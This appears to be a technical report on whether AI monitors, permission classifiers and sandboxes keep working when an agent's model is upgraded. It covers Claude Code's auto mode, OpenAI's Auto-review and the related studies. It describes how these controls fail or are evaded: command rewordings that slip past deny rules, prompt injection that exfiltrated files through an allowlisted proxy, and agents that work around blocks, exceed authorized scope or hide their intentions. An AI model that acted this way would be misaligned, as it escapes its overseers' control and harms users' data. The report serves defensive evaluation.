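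A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a developer needs a control safety case once a model is capable of causing harm. The developer has to show that the safeguards would catch harmful behavior, and tests this by having people try to make the safeguards fail. The case rests on what the model can do and doesn't require proof that its intentions are good.

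The monitor's reliability therefore depends on how capable the watched model is. If a stronger model replaces it, the monitor has to be reassessed, because the old tests covered only the old model's abilities and the new model may be able to do things the monitor was never shown to catch.

In trusted monitoring, the developer can't always upgrade the monitor to keep up with newer agents. Phuong and colleagues count a model as trusted if it is incapable of dangerous adversarial reasoning, and a monitor strong enough for the newest agents may no longer qualify. They suggest that the untrusted model could then do the monitoring, but no one has yet developed the precautions this would need. Their plan adds more demanding safeguards as models become more capable, and they expect control to become infeasible for vastly superintelligent AI.

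Researchers have tested monitors on new models mainly with ordinary failures, in agents that had no reason to avoid detection. Good results in these tests suggest that a monitor will still catch mistakes after the model is replaced, but they can't restore a control safety case.

### The same work with a new model

Gill and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests. They collected runs from three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) covering customer service, software function calls, and medical diagnosis. Three models of different strength, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5-mini, attempted each task 50 times.

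An existing text encoder turned every action and every tool result into a list of numbers. A small network, Precog-RM, then learned to turn each whole run into a point, so that successful runs of a task lay close together and failed runs lay elsewhere. To judge a new task, the monitor needs four successful and four failed runs of it. It averages each group and measures how far a new run is from the two averages. If f is the distance to the failed runs and s the distance to the successful ones,

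estimated chance of failure = e^(−f) / (e^(−f) + e^(−s)).

With f = 1 and s = 2, the estimate is 73%.

The team trained versions of the network on runs from different models and tested all of them on tasks held out from training. The table shows the AUROC for each watched model, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Watched model | Trained on one other model | Trained on both other models | Trained on the watched model only |
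|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.772 | 0.801 | 0.827 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.817 | 0.868 | 0.886 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.795 | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| Average | 0.795 | 0.835 | 0.858 |

When trained on two other models, the monitor misranked only about two more pairs in a hundred than a monitor trained on the watched model itself. The extra model added no new tasks, so the improvement came from the variety of models. A company can therefore expect its monitor to carry over better if it keeps records from several past models rather than only the latest.

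Upgrades usually replace a weaker model with a stronger one. The closest match in the table is the network trained on the two weaker models and tested on the strongest, DeepSeek-V3.2. Its AUROC of 0.801 is the lowest in that column, but monitors trained and tested on the same model also scored lowest on DeepSeek, so changing models lowered the score by about as much as it did for the other two. All three models are much weaker than the best agents of late 2026.

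The monitor also had eight labeled runs of every task from each new model. With those runs, even a network with random weights averaged 0.77, and training on one other model raised that only to 0.795. The labeled runs therefore matter a great deal, and an operator would have to collect them after each replacement. Precog-RM predicts whether a task will succeed, not whether the agent behaves well. An agent can finish a task by deleting files it had no permission to touch.

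Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, used a simpler kind of monitor. It reduces each step to a type of action, such as "search" or "edit", and counts how often each type follows each other type. A step that usually follows the current one is unsurprising, while a rare step is surprising:

surprise = −log₂(share of past cases in which this step came next).

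A step that came next in half of past cases has a surprise of 1, and one that came next in an eighth of them has a surprise of 3. The monitor combines these values with other measures, such as error rates, to predict failure. On customer-service tasks, its AUROC averaged 0.877 when it was trained and tested on the same model, and 0.786 when it was tested on a different one. This 0.09 drop is larger than the drop between the first and last columns of the table above, where the monitor had access to labeled runs from the new model.

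Cho and colleagues think the harness shapes the pattern of actions more than the model does. When they counted the steps separately for each of four models, 80% to 92% of the transitions belonged to a shared core. This would explain why monitors carry over at all. It also suggests that they are limited when a new model comes with new tools, such as a web browser, because its records will contain types of action that the monitors have no counts for.

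Two other studies found modest losses. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) tested programs that decide when to step in during an agent's run. It trained them on runs from Qwen2.5-7B and tested them on Llama-3.1-8B, and also did the reverse. The programs' regret (how much worse their decisions were than the best available ones) stayed within 0.05 of the figure for the original model on all four benchmarks. Both models are small and similar in size, so this is an easier test than a typical upgrade.

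The remaining study, *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), built a monitor that checks a robot's camera images and planned movements for signs of failure. It uses nothing from inside the control policy, the model that steers the robot. The evaluation score rewards early alarms on failed runs and penalizes false alarms on successful ones. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that raises one at the start of every run.

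On the π0 policy, ReAP scored 0.780 after training on π0 and 0.746 after training on a different policy, OpenVLA. On OpenVLA, it scored 0.701 after training on OpenVLA and 0.629 after training on π0. It kept most of its advantage over the 0.5 baseline in both cases, without adjustment to the new policy. Failures such as a dropped plate probably look much the same whichever policy moved the arm.

### A new kind of work

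Monitors lose much more when the tasks change than when the policy changes. When the ReAP team trained its monitor on seven tasks with OpenVLA and tested it on three others, the score fell to 0.568. The monitor kept about a third of its advantage over the baseline, compared with about two thirds when only the policy changed. This happened even though the team reset the alarm thresholds using runs of the new tasks. Results varied a lot between repeated trainings, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

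Gill and colleagues found a sharper contrast between familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks. Their monitor handled new tasks well if they came from a benchmark in its training data, such as a request from a different customer. On an unfamiliar benchmark, it did worse than the network with random weights. After training on customer service alone, for example, its AUROC on medical diagnosis was 0.619, compared with 0.678 for the random network. Adding a second benchmark to the training data barely helped.

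The likely reason is that a new model doing the same job uses the same tools and makes similar mistakes, while a new job changes what counts as a mistake. An agent that keeps asking a customer for the same order number is probably stuck, but a medical agent that keeps asking a patient about symptoms may be doing its job well.

A single monitor trained on all three benchmarks scored nearly as well as three specialized versions: 0.908, 0.870 and 0.789, compared with 0.923, 0.879 and 0.793. An operator who expects an agent's duties to grow can add records of the new work to the training data without losing much accuracy on the old work. Companies often give an agent new duties because its new model can handle them, so the model and the duties may change at the same time.

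Monitors built from language models work better on new tasks because the operator can describe the tasks in words. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained Qwen3 models to classify whether a user was asking for help with a cyberattack. They then tested the models on records of agents at work, asking whether the agent had done something dangerous that nobody requested. Training on the cyberattack question produced 75% of the improvement that came from training directly on agent records.

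Training on less similar subjects helped less. But adding cyberattack examples to a small set of agent records kept improving the monitor even when they outnumbered the agent records 14 to 1. This is useful when a company has just replaced its model and has few labeled records of the new agent. Synthetic agent runs can help too. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that monitor instructions chosen for their results on synthetic runs also tended to do better on more realistic ones.

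Martin and Roger also found two ways this training can make a monitor worse. Sometimes the monitor applied a broader rule than the one in its instructions. After training on cyberattacks, it also flagged chemical harms and misinformation when asked only about cyberattacks. At other times it answered the question from its training instead of the new one. When it was asked whether the user was French, it answered yes for harmful conversations like those in its training data, although it had answered correctly before training.

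Martin and Roger call this second fault sticking. It occurs when the text stays similar but the question changes. A company could trigger it by rewriting the rules for a new model while keeping the monitor and the agent's work the same. Further training on general instructions largely removed both faults and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original question.

### Reading the reasoning of unfamiliar models

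Yan and colleagues built OwlSight, a monitor with 4 billion weights that reads an agent's written reasoning. The operator chooses what it looks for by writing a question. The question can be narrow, such as whether a claim by an authority pushed the model toward answer B, or broad, such as whether the model showed sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

The team scored OwlSight by multiplying the share of positive cases it caught by the share of negative cases it passed. A monitor that catches 80% of positive cases and passes 90% of negative cases scores 72 out of 100. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that decides by coin flip scores 25.

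The team tested OwlSight on reasoning from Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash, which it had never trained on, and left its threshold unchanged. Each cell gives the score for the narrow question, then the broad one. The standard test used different runs, so comparisons with it are rough.

| What the monitor looked for | Standard test | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a particular skill | 75.9 / 72.3 | 82.1 / 84.9 | 76.0 / 82.3 |
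| Sycophancy | 78.5 / 78.5 | 86.1 / 85.0 | 75.5 / 87.8 |
| Instruction following | 38.8 / 39.3 | 38.1 / 33.3 | 15.4 / 15.6 |

OwlSight beat two general-purpose models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 13 of 16 comparisons when an additional category, reasoning method, is counted. These comparisons left out Qwen3.8-Flash, which had come within two points of OwlSight on the standard test's narrow questions. A general-purpose model might therefore be as good a choice for reading a new model's reasoning.

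On instruction following in GLM's reasoning, OwlSight did worse than a coin flip. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 35.8 and 33.0 on the same reasoning, so the reasoning was usable. A badly placed threshold could explain OwlSight's result. For example, a monitor that correctly passes 97% of negative cases but catches only 16% of positive ones would score 15.5, even if it ranked the cases well and needed only a new threshold.

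An average over the categories would hide this failure, since OwlSight did well on GLM in the other three. OwlSight also did more than twice as well on Kimi as on GLM with the same question. An operator therefore has to test each question separately on each new model.

### When a new model shows less of its reasoning

A reasoning monitor can also fail because the new model doesn't expose its raw reasoning. Claude Fable 5 customers can't get its raw reasoning, and only one of the three models that Gill and colleagues tested made its reasoning available. If the new model returns no reasoning, the monitor has nothing to check and the operator will notice quickly. If it returns a summary, the monitor still produces scores, but the summary may omit the evidence the monitor needs.

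Yan and colleagues estimated the effect by rewriting the reasoning in their standard test. Shortening it reduced OwlSight's average score from 69.6 to 65.5 on narrow questions and from 66.8 to 60.8 on broad ones. Making the relevant clues less explicit reduced the scores further, to 63.5 and 56.4. Scores fell more on broad questions, so an operator who doesn't know exactly what to look for would lose more. Real summaries could lower the scores more than the shortened versions did, because the team deliberately kept the important logical steps.

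Even full reasoning can become less informative as training continues. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models on mathematics, code, science and instruction following. They planted hints in test questions and had a monitor judge from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. The monitor's results usually improved early in training and then leveled off or got worse. For example, training on mathematics beyond the first 300 steps lowered the score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

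Gains in ability did not reliably make the reasoning easier to monitor, and sometimes one improved while the other got worse. Reasoning on harder tasks was consistently harder to monitor. Both findings matter for upgrades, since companies tend to give harder work to a more capable model. But the two models had only 1.5 billion and 4 billion weights, so the pattern may differ in large models.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) explains why readable reasoning isn't guaranteed. Ordinary training rewards a model for completing its tasks, so the reasoning contains what a monitor needs only if that also helps with the task. Developers can train for readability directly, but they often don't know in advance what a monitor will have to look for. Training data can help even when they don't know this. When Xiong and colleagues added a final stage of instruction-following practice, the larger model's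 best score was 0.64, compared with 0.54 without any such practice.

A safety case can also depend on readable reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes one with two parts. The developer shows first that the model lacks dangerous abilities without written reasoning, and second that a monitor can detect any dangerous abilities that written reasoning adds. A new model could break the first part if it can do more without written reasoning, or the second if it reasons in a form the monitor can't follow. The developer would have to retest both parts even if the monitor still did well at catching ordinary mistakes.

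A monitor that checks only actions avoids this problem, and for some purposes it loses little accuracy. In one test by Gill and colleagues, simple classifiers that predicted success from actions and tool results had an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.886 for reasoning alone and 0.906 for both combined. The test covered one model on customer-service tasks, where failures usually show in the agent's actions. Reasoning is probably more valuable for detecting bad intentions, which may appear in the reasoning well before any harmful action, as in the OpenAI incident.

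Phuong and colleagues write that without readable reasoning, developers would be closer to the position of a company watching for disloyal employees, whose thoughts it can't read. Developers would still have some advantages, such as control over an agent's memory. Before replacing a model, an operator can measure how much the monitor relies on readable reasoning by removing the reasoning from the old model's records and running the monitor again. The additional misses show how much other safeguards would have to catch if the new model's reasoning were hidden.

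## Permission systems as agents become more capable

A permission system checks an action before the agent takes it, so it can stop the agent from deleting the wrong files. A monitor that reviews the work afterwards may report the mistake, but only after the files are gone. The permission check can be a fixed rule, a person who answers a prompt, or a second model that reviews the action in the person's place. None of the three needs access to the agent's weights, so a company can keep them all when it replaces the model.

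### "Clean up old branches"

The branch deletion in Anthropic's incident log began when a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

Fixed rules compare the text of a command with a list. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets matching commands run, a deny rule blocks them, and an ask rule requires the user's approval first. Developers can store these rules with a project's code and share them across a company, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. A company could deny every command that begins with `git push origin --delete`, a common way to delete a shared branch. The rule would work the same way with any model, but it would block the deletion even when the user wanted it. It would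 also miss `git push origin :old-login`, which deletes a branch too. A more capable model is more likely to find such alternatives or write a script with the same effect.

When a human must approve a command, Claude Code displays it and waits. Only the user knows what they meant by "old branches". But the command may contain a pattern instead of branch names, so the user has to work out which branches it would delete.

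A reviewing model receives the request and the command. Anthropic says its reviewer would block this deletion of remote branches because the request was vague, the action was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. The reviewer doesn't need a rule for each form of the command, but it has to infer what the user authorized, and it can get that wrong.

### Why human approval wears out

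Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change, shell command (a text instruction to the operating system) and network connection. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, meaning that users paid less attention to each prompt as they got more of them. Users accepted about 93% of prompts, and 97% by August 2026.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3% of the individual permission prompts, which suggests that they read the plans more closely. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless.

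Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode, Claude Code's reviewing model, blocked 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers rejected only 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring both approvals would have caught less than one percentage point more of the commands than auto mode alone.

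The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. Testers also seemed to pay less attention as a session went on. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, although those who got through that many prompts may have been the people who clicked faster.

Human approval technically depends on the model almost not at all, because an approval prompt can display a command from any model. But it becomes less effective as models improve, because their commands get longer and harder to understand, and people run more agents at once. If each agent produces 20 approval prompts an hour, five agents produce 100, or one every 36 seconds. Anthropic found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupted the agent more often. Supervising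 by interruption requires noticing when an agent goes off track, which is harder when several are running.

As agents spread beyond programming, more of their users can't judge the commands they are asked to approve. Anthropic considered permission prompts a poor fit for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, and relied on isolation instead.

Tired users also write rules that remove the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any program. Such a rule stays in the settings when the model changes, but a more capable model can do much more with Python than the old one could, so the remaining protection is weaker.

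### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 to replace most permission prompts while still checking actions. An action goes through several steps in order, and the first step that applies determines the outcome.

Auto mode applies the user's own rules first, but ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. It then allows edits inside the project folder and the use of tools on a fixed list of safe ones. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

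The classifier is a language model with a long prompt. The fixed part of the prompt has instructions for working out what an action does. For example, if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier has to judge the program, not just the command that starts it. The prompt also has a rule that everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user approves it.

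Operators can edit the rest of the prompt, which lists trusted systems, kinds of action to block, and exceptions. The original version had more than twenty block rules against actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs, and searching stored credentials for usable access tokens. Because these rules are instructions to a model, they are less binding than a deny rule. Anthropic warns that an exception added by one developer can override a company's block rule inside the classifier, whereas a deny rule set by the company takes effect before the classifier runs and can't be overridden.

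The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model receives the same input again and is asked to reason before deciding. This second stage can release an action that the first stage flagged, but it never examines one that the first stage allowed. It therefore reduces false positives but cannot reduce misses, and it adds a miss whenever it releases an action that should have been blocked.

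After a block, the agent can try a safer approach, but control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, false positives alone would produce twenty blocks after about 5,000 calls, so a model that works for longer will reach this limit more often. When no user was present, the March version ended the run at the limit. By November, Anthropic had changed this so that the agent keeps working without running the blocked action.

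Auto mode also checks work that one agent hands to another. Inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so an unauthorized task would look authorized. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts and the subagent's work when it finishes.

### Why the agent's words are withheld

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because the agent's explanations and tool results could mislead it. An agent that has decided to delete a branch may write that the user "implicitly approved" the deletion, and a classifier that read this might allow it. Tool results could contain instructions planted by an attacker.

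Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages instead gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

This design makes the classifier easier to keep when the model changes. The classifier works whether or not the new model shows its reasoning, and a more persuasive model gains no advantage. The drawback is that the classifier has less information. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

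Anthropic has since added some information from sources it considers safer. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples of harmful agent behavior, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context of this kind. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The new version also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set that Anthropic never had access to.

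### What 52 actions can show

Anthropic's March results also cover 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, alongside the ordinary tool calls and the 52 real overeager actions.

| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, if a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

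The 17% is a rough figure because it represents only about 9 missed actions. The sample is large enough to show that auto mode is much better than no check and that its misses are common, but too small to show whether a new version is better. Confirming a drop from 17% to 10% would take about 370 actions per version, if the two versions were tested on different actions.

The sample has other weaknesses. It includes only actions that an employee rejected or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these same 52 actions, so the results may be worse on new ones. The actions came from models in use by March 2026, and the 17% may not apply to their successors.

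Later miss rates are lower, at 11% in the study with paid testers and 7% on Apollo's attacks. They don't establish a trend, because each comes from a different kind of test.

### Which model does the reviewing

In March, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By September, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it ran on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, whichever model the user had selected for the agent. A user can therefore switch the agent from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without changing the classifier.

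If Sonnet 5 is unavailable, the agent's own model usually does the reviewing instead, and it may miss the same problems the agent missed. Since November, users have also been able to choose the reviewer. Anthropic is also moving the review onto its own servers, where it happens as part of the agent's requests to the model.

Auto mode doesn't support every Claude model. In September, the agent had to run on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, a later version of either, or a Fable model. Anthropic has since added Haiku 5.5, but older models such as Opus 4.5 remain excluded. This may be because auto mode relies on how the agent responds to a block. If the agent looks for a way around the block instead of a safer approach, as Mythos 5.1 occasionally did, each further attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake.

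Anthropic revised the default rule lists in at least eight releases between versions 2.1.195 and 2.1.261 of Claude Code. The additions included blocks on disabling security tests and on browser actions that could leak page contents. Some of the new rules concern browsers and messages between agents, so they probably followed changes in what agents could do. Anthropic also relaxed some rules. Before version 2.1.203, the classifier blocked every direct push (upload of changes) to a project's main branch, but by version 2.1.211 it allowed pushes to almost any branch of the project, subject to checks on their content.

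Since March, Anthropic has changed the reviewer's model, its rules and some of its inputs. The design choices that have lasted are the order of the steps, the two stages and the decision to withhold the agent's words.

The software can run with another company's model as the reviewer. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) kept auto mode's rules and prompt but set the classifier to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. *Auto Mode*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen Code, describes a similar two-stage reviewer that runs on a fast model if the user has chosen one. By default it runs on the agent's own model, so replacing that model also replaces the reviewer, and the operator has to retest both.

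### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex relies more on its sandbox. Actions that stay inside the sandbox run without review, and a separate agent reviews requests to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from use inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. In 4 of those 7 cases the agent found a safer alternative, so 3 actions led to an interruption instead of 720.

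Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and tool results, though not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains, so it can check who owns a branch before approving its deletion. But an attacker or the agent could use the text it reads to mislead it.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 83% because Anthropic's actions came from real sessions. They also warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and that the reviewer doesn't protect against an agent that hides its intentions. Such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

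A permission system's contribution is hard to separate from the model's. In a July test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% with the Auto-review approval system, so Auto-review stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would have worked. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% did when the same kind of agent ran without it. Because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack by themselves, this result is little evidence of how well auto mode would protect a weaker model.

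### When the user hasn't stated the limits

Independent tests found much higher miss rates on vague requests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, including branch cleanup. The tasks came from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) and were written to be ambiguous. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent should be allowed to delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't say so.

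The three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope. They blocked harmless actions at about the same rate as harmful ones, so there was no clear evidence that they could tell the two apart.

These results are consistent with Anthropic's 17%. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the agent's tool results, so no reviewer could have known it, however capable. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

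| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | Harmless actions blocked, original request | Harmless actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The Claude Code figures come from only 24 out-of-scope actions. On the original requests, its reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three rounds, so its decision on the same action can change between rounds.

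A stronger reviewing model helped much less than the added sentence. With the original requests, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24 when Opus 5.5 replaced Sonnet 5, but only because Opus 5.5 refused all 197 second-stage requests. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, the number of harmless actions Claude Code blocked rose from 23 to 134 of 224.

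A company that upgraded its reviewer this way might think the reviewer had become safer when it had stopped working. The cause may have been a detail of the request format, since Yang and colleagues apparently got answers from Opus 5.5 in a similar reviewer after renaming one field. A new reviewer model therefore needs its own tests, even if the agent's model stays the same.

The experiment also measured how withholding tool results affects review. Yang and colleagues built a common reviewer that could run on nine different models. Even with the scope stated, it missed 60% of wrongly cancelled jobs when it received only the job numbers. Adding the tool results, which showed who owned each job, cut this to 4%. Those results contained no planted instructions, so the test doesn't measure the extra risk of letting the reviewer read them.

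Stating the limits also improved the agents' behavior. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. This effect seems to carry over between models. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ran otherwise identical tasks with and without statements of what the user had authorized. Without them, the share of runs with overeager actions was 12 to 17 percentage points higher on every model they compared across agents.

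Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's answers, so the sentences were always complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits. A limit stated early in a long session may also disappear, because Claude Code shortens old conversation to make room, and the classifier can apply only the limits that remain. For a limit that must hold throughout, Anthropic recommends a deny rule. But when an agent uses a feature called Code Mode to run commands from inside code it has written, it can phrase them in ways that the rule doesn't match.

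## Sandboxes with a stronger model inside

A sandbox avoids this weakness of deny rules because it limits what a command can reach, however the agent words it. But it still works only if the model can't find a way out.

### How isolation works

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to send a request to the kernel, the central part of the operating system, and the kernel can refuse. Forms of isolation differ in how much the agent's programs share with the rest of the computer.

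In a process sandbox, the agent's commands run as ordinary programs on the user's computer, and the kernel applies extra limits to them. Claude Code uses existing tools for this, Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. This kind of sandbox starts quickly, but it shares the computer's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape.

A container gives programs their own set of files and hides the computer's other programs from them. Ordinary containers still share the computer's kernel. gVisor adds a separate program that handles most requests before they reach the real kernel.

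A virtual machine has its own kernel, files and list of running programs. A program called a hypervisor separates it from the physical computer. An agent that took full control of the virtual machine's kernel would still have to get past the hypervisor.

Any of these can limit both files and network connections, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why an agent's sandbox needs both. An agent under an attacker's influence could send out the user's secret keys if it had no network limits, or change files elsewhere on the computer to regain network access if it had no file limits. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read nearly everything on the computer by default, so preventing leaks depends mainly on the network limit unless the user also blocks reading.

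Egress control is control over the traffic that leaves a sandbox. Claude Code sends this traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an allowlist of approved ones.

Operators can also keep credentials outside the sandbox. In the web version of Claude Code, the sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. When the agent uploads code to GitHub, the proxy checks this credential and confirms that the upload goes to the permitted branch. If both checks pass, the proxy adds the user's real access token and forwards the request. The token never enters the sandbox, so a new model that was better at finding credentials would still find only the limited one.

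### Three products, three arrangements

In May 2026, Anthropic compared the isolation in its three main agent products.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Process sandbox on the user's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Files within reach | Temporary files for one session | Project folder for writing, most files for reading | Folders the user selects |
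| Overhead | Starting a container | Low | Starting a full virtual machine |
| User has to understand commands | No | Yes | No |

Code that runs in claude.ai doesn't run on the user's computer, so it can do little damage there, but it also can't work directly on the user's files. Claude Code needs access to those files to be useful. Its users are mostly developers, who can judge an unusual command when the sandbox blocks it.

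The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, because commands that stay within its limits need no approval. This figure measures interruptions, not safety, although a person who gets fewer prompts may read each one more carefully.

Cowork's users often can't judge whether a command is safe, so Anthropic gave it a boundary that is always on. Users can share a folder as read-only, with full access, or with permission to write but not delete. Two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside its own kernel, so they would still work if the agent took control of that kernel.

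Anthropic later moved parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine. At first the whole agent ran inside, so Cowork stopped working if the machine failed to start. Now the loop that calls the model runs outside, while the code that the agent writes still runs inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still limits the code. Anthropic also moved out the local connectors that link Cowork to other programs, partly because some of them have to work with databases on the user's computer. The virtual machine doesn't limit what these connectors can do, but company administrators decide which ones to allow.

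Isolation also made Cowork harder to monitor. Many companies install security software on every computer to look for suspicious programs, but this software can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that moves its agents into virtual machines may therefore gain a stronger boundary but lose some ability to notice an attack in progress.

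### Why the limit carries over to a new model

When a command tries to open a forbidden file, the kernel decides based on the file and the rule, regardless of which model wrote the command or why. The same limits apply to every program the command starts. An operator can replace the model without retraining anything, collecting labels or resetting a threshold.

Anthropic has open-sourced Claude Code's sandbox, and developers can use it to contain programs that don't use AI. This is good evidence that the sandbox doesn't rely on a particular model's inputs or outputs.

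The limit helps only if the sandbox is running. According to Anthropic's sandboxing documentation, if Claude Code can't start the sandbox, it shows a warning and by default runs commands without the sandbox. The agent can also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permission checks. Companies can turn off both behaviors, and they have good reason to do so before moving to a model that works unsupervised for hours.

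The sandbox also has to cover the tools the agent uses. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files follow the permission system instead, and when Claude operates the screen, it uses the real desktop. If a new model uses the screen more than the old one did, more of its work happens outside the sandbox, even though the sandbox hasn't changed. An operator can find such gaps by listing the new model's tools and checking what contains each one.

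### What held and what failed

Anthropic reports that the long-tested parts of its isolation (gVisor, the hypervisors and the kernel's filters) held up across all three products. In its most consequential incident, the part that failed was a proxy Anthropic had built itself.

Its explanation is that skilled attackers had been trying to break the standard components long before AI agents existed, and the components' developers had fixed many of the flaws. New code around those components has had much less testing. Reports of flaws in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026 fit this explanation. Three of the flaws let a project's files run code before the user had said whether to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before loading the project's settings. These flaws didn't depend on the model's abilities, since the code ran before the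 agent had done anything.

The proxy failed because its allowlist included the address of Anthropic's servers, which Cowork has to contact to work. An outsider reported that hidden instructions in a file could get Claude to upload the user's other files to someone else's Anthropic account. The proxy checked the destination, found it on the list and let the files through.

A rule that checks only a destination's address permits everything that can be done there. On a large online service, that includes using any function, such as search, file storage or messaging, with any account, including an attacker's. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" rather than a filter on destinations. Its documentation warns that approving a broad address such as GitHub's can let data leak, because the built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic and so can't check its contents.

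Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's servers. The proxy accepts only requests with the credential issued for that session, so files can no longer go to a stranger's account. Operators can apply the same idea to other services by checking the account and the action as well as the address, but they have to write and maintain rules for each service.

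Giving an agent the right account may not restrict it enough. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a gym-reservation agent whose permissions limited which service it could call, but not whose reservations it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each action to a particular person, resource and condition.

A more capable model makes a broad allowlist riskier. If an operator approves 20 services with 50 functions each, the model can use 1,000 functions, and the operator has probably thought about only a few of them. A weak model might use the same handful every day, but a stronger one that runs into an obstacle is more likely to find another function that gets around it.

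### Capability dependence in practice

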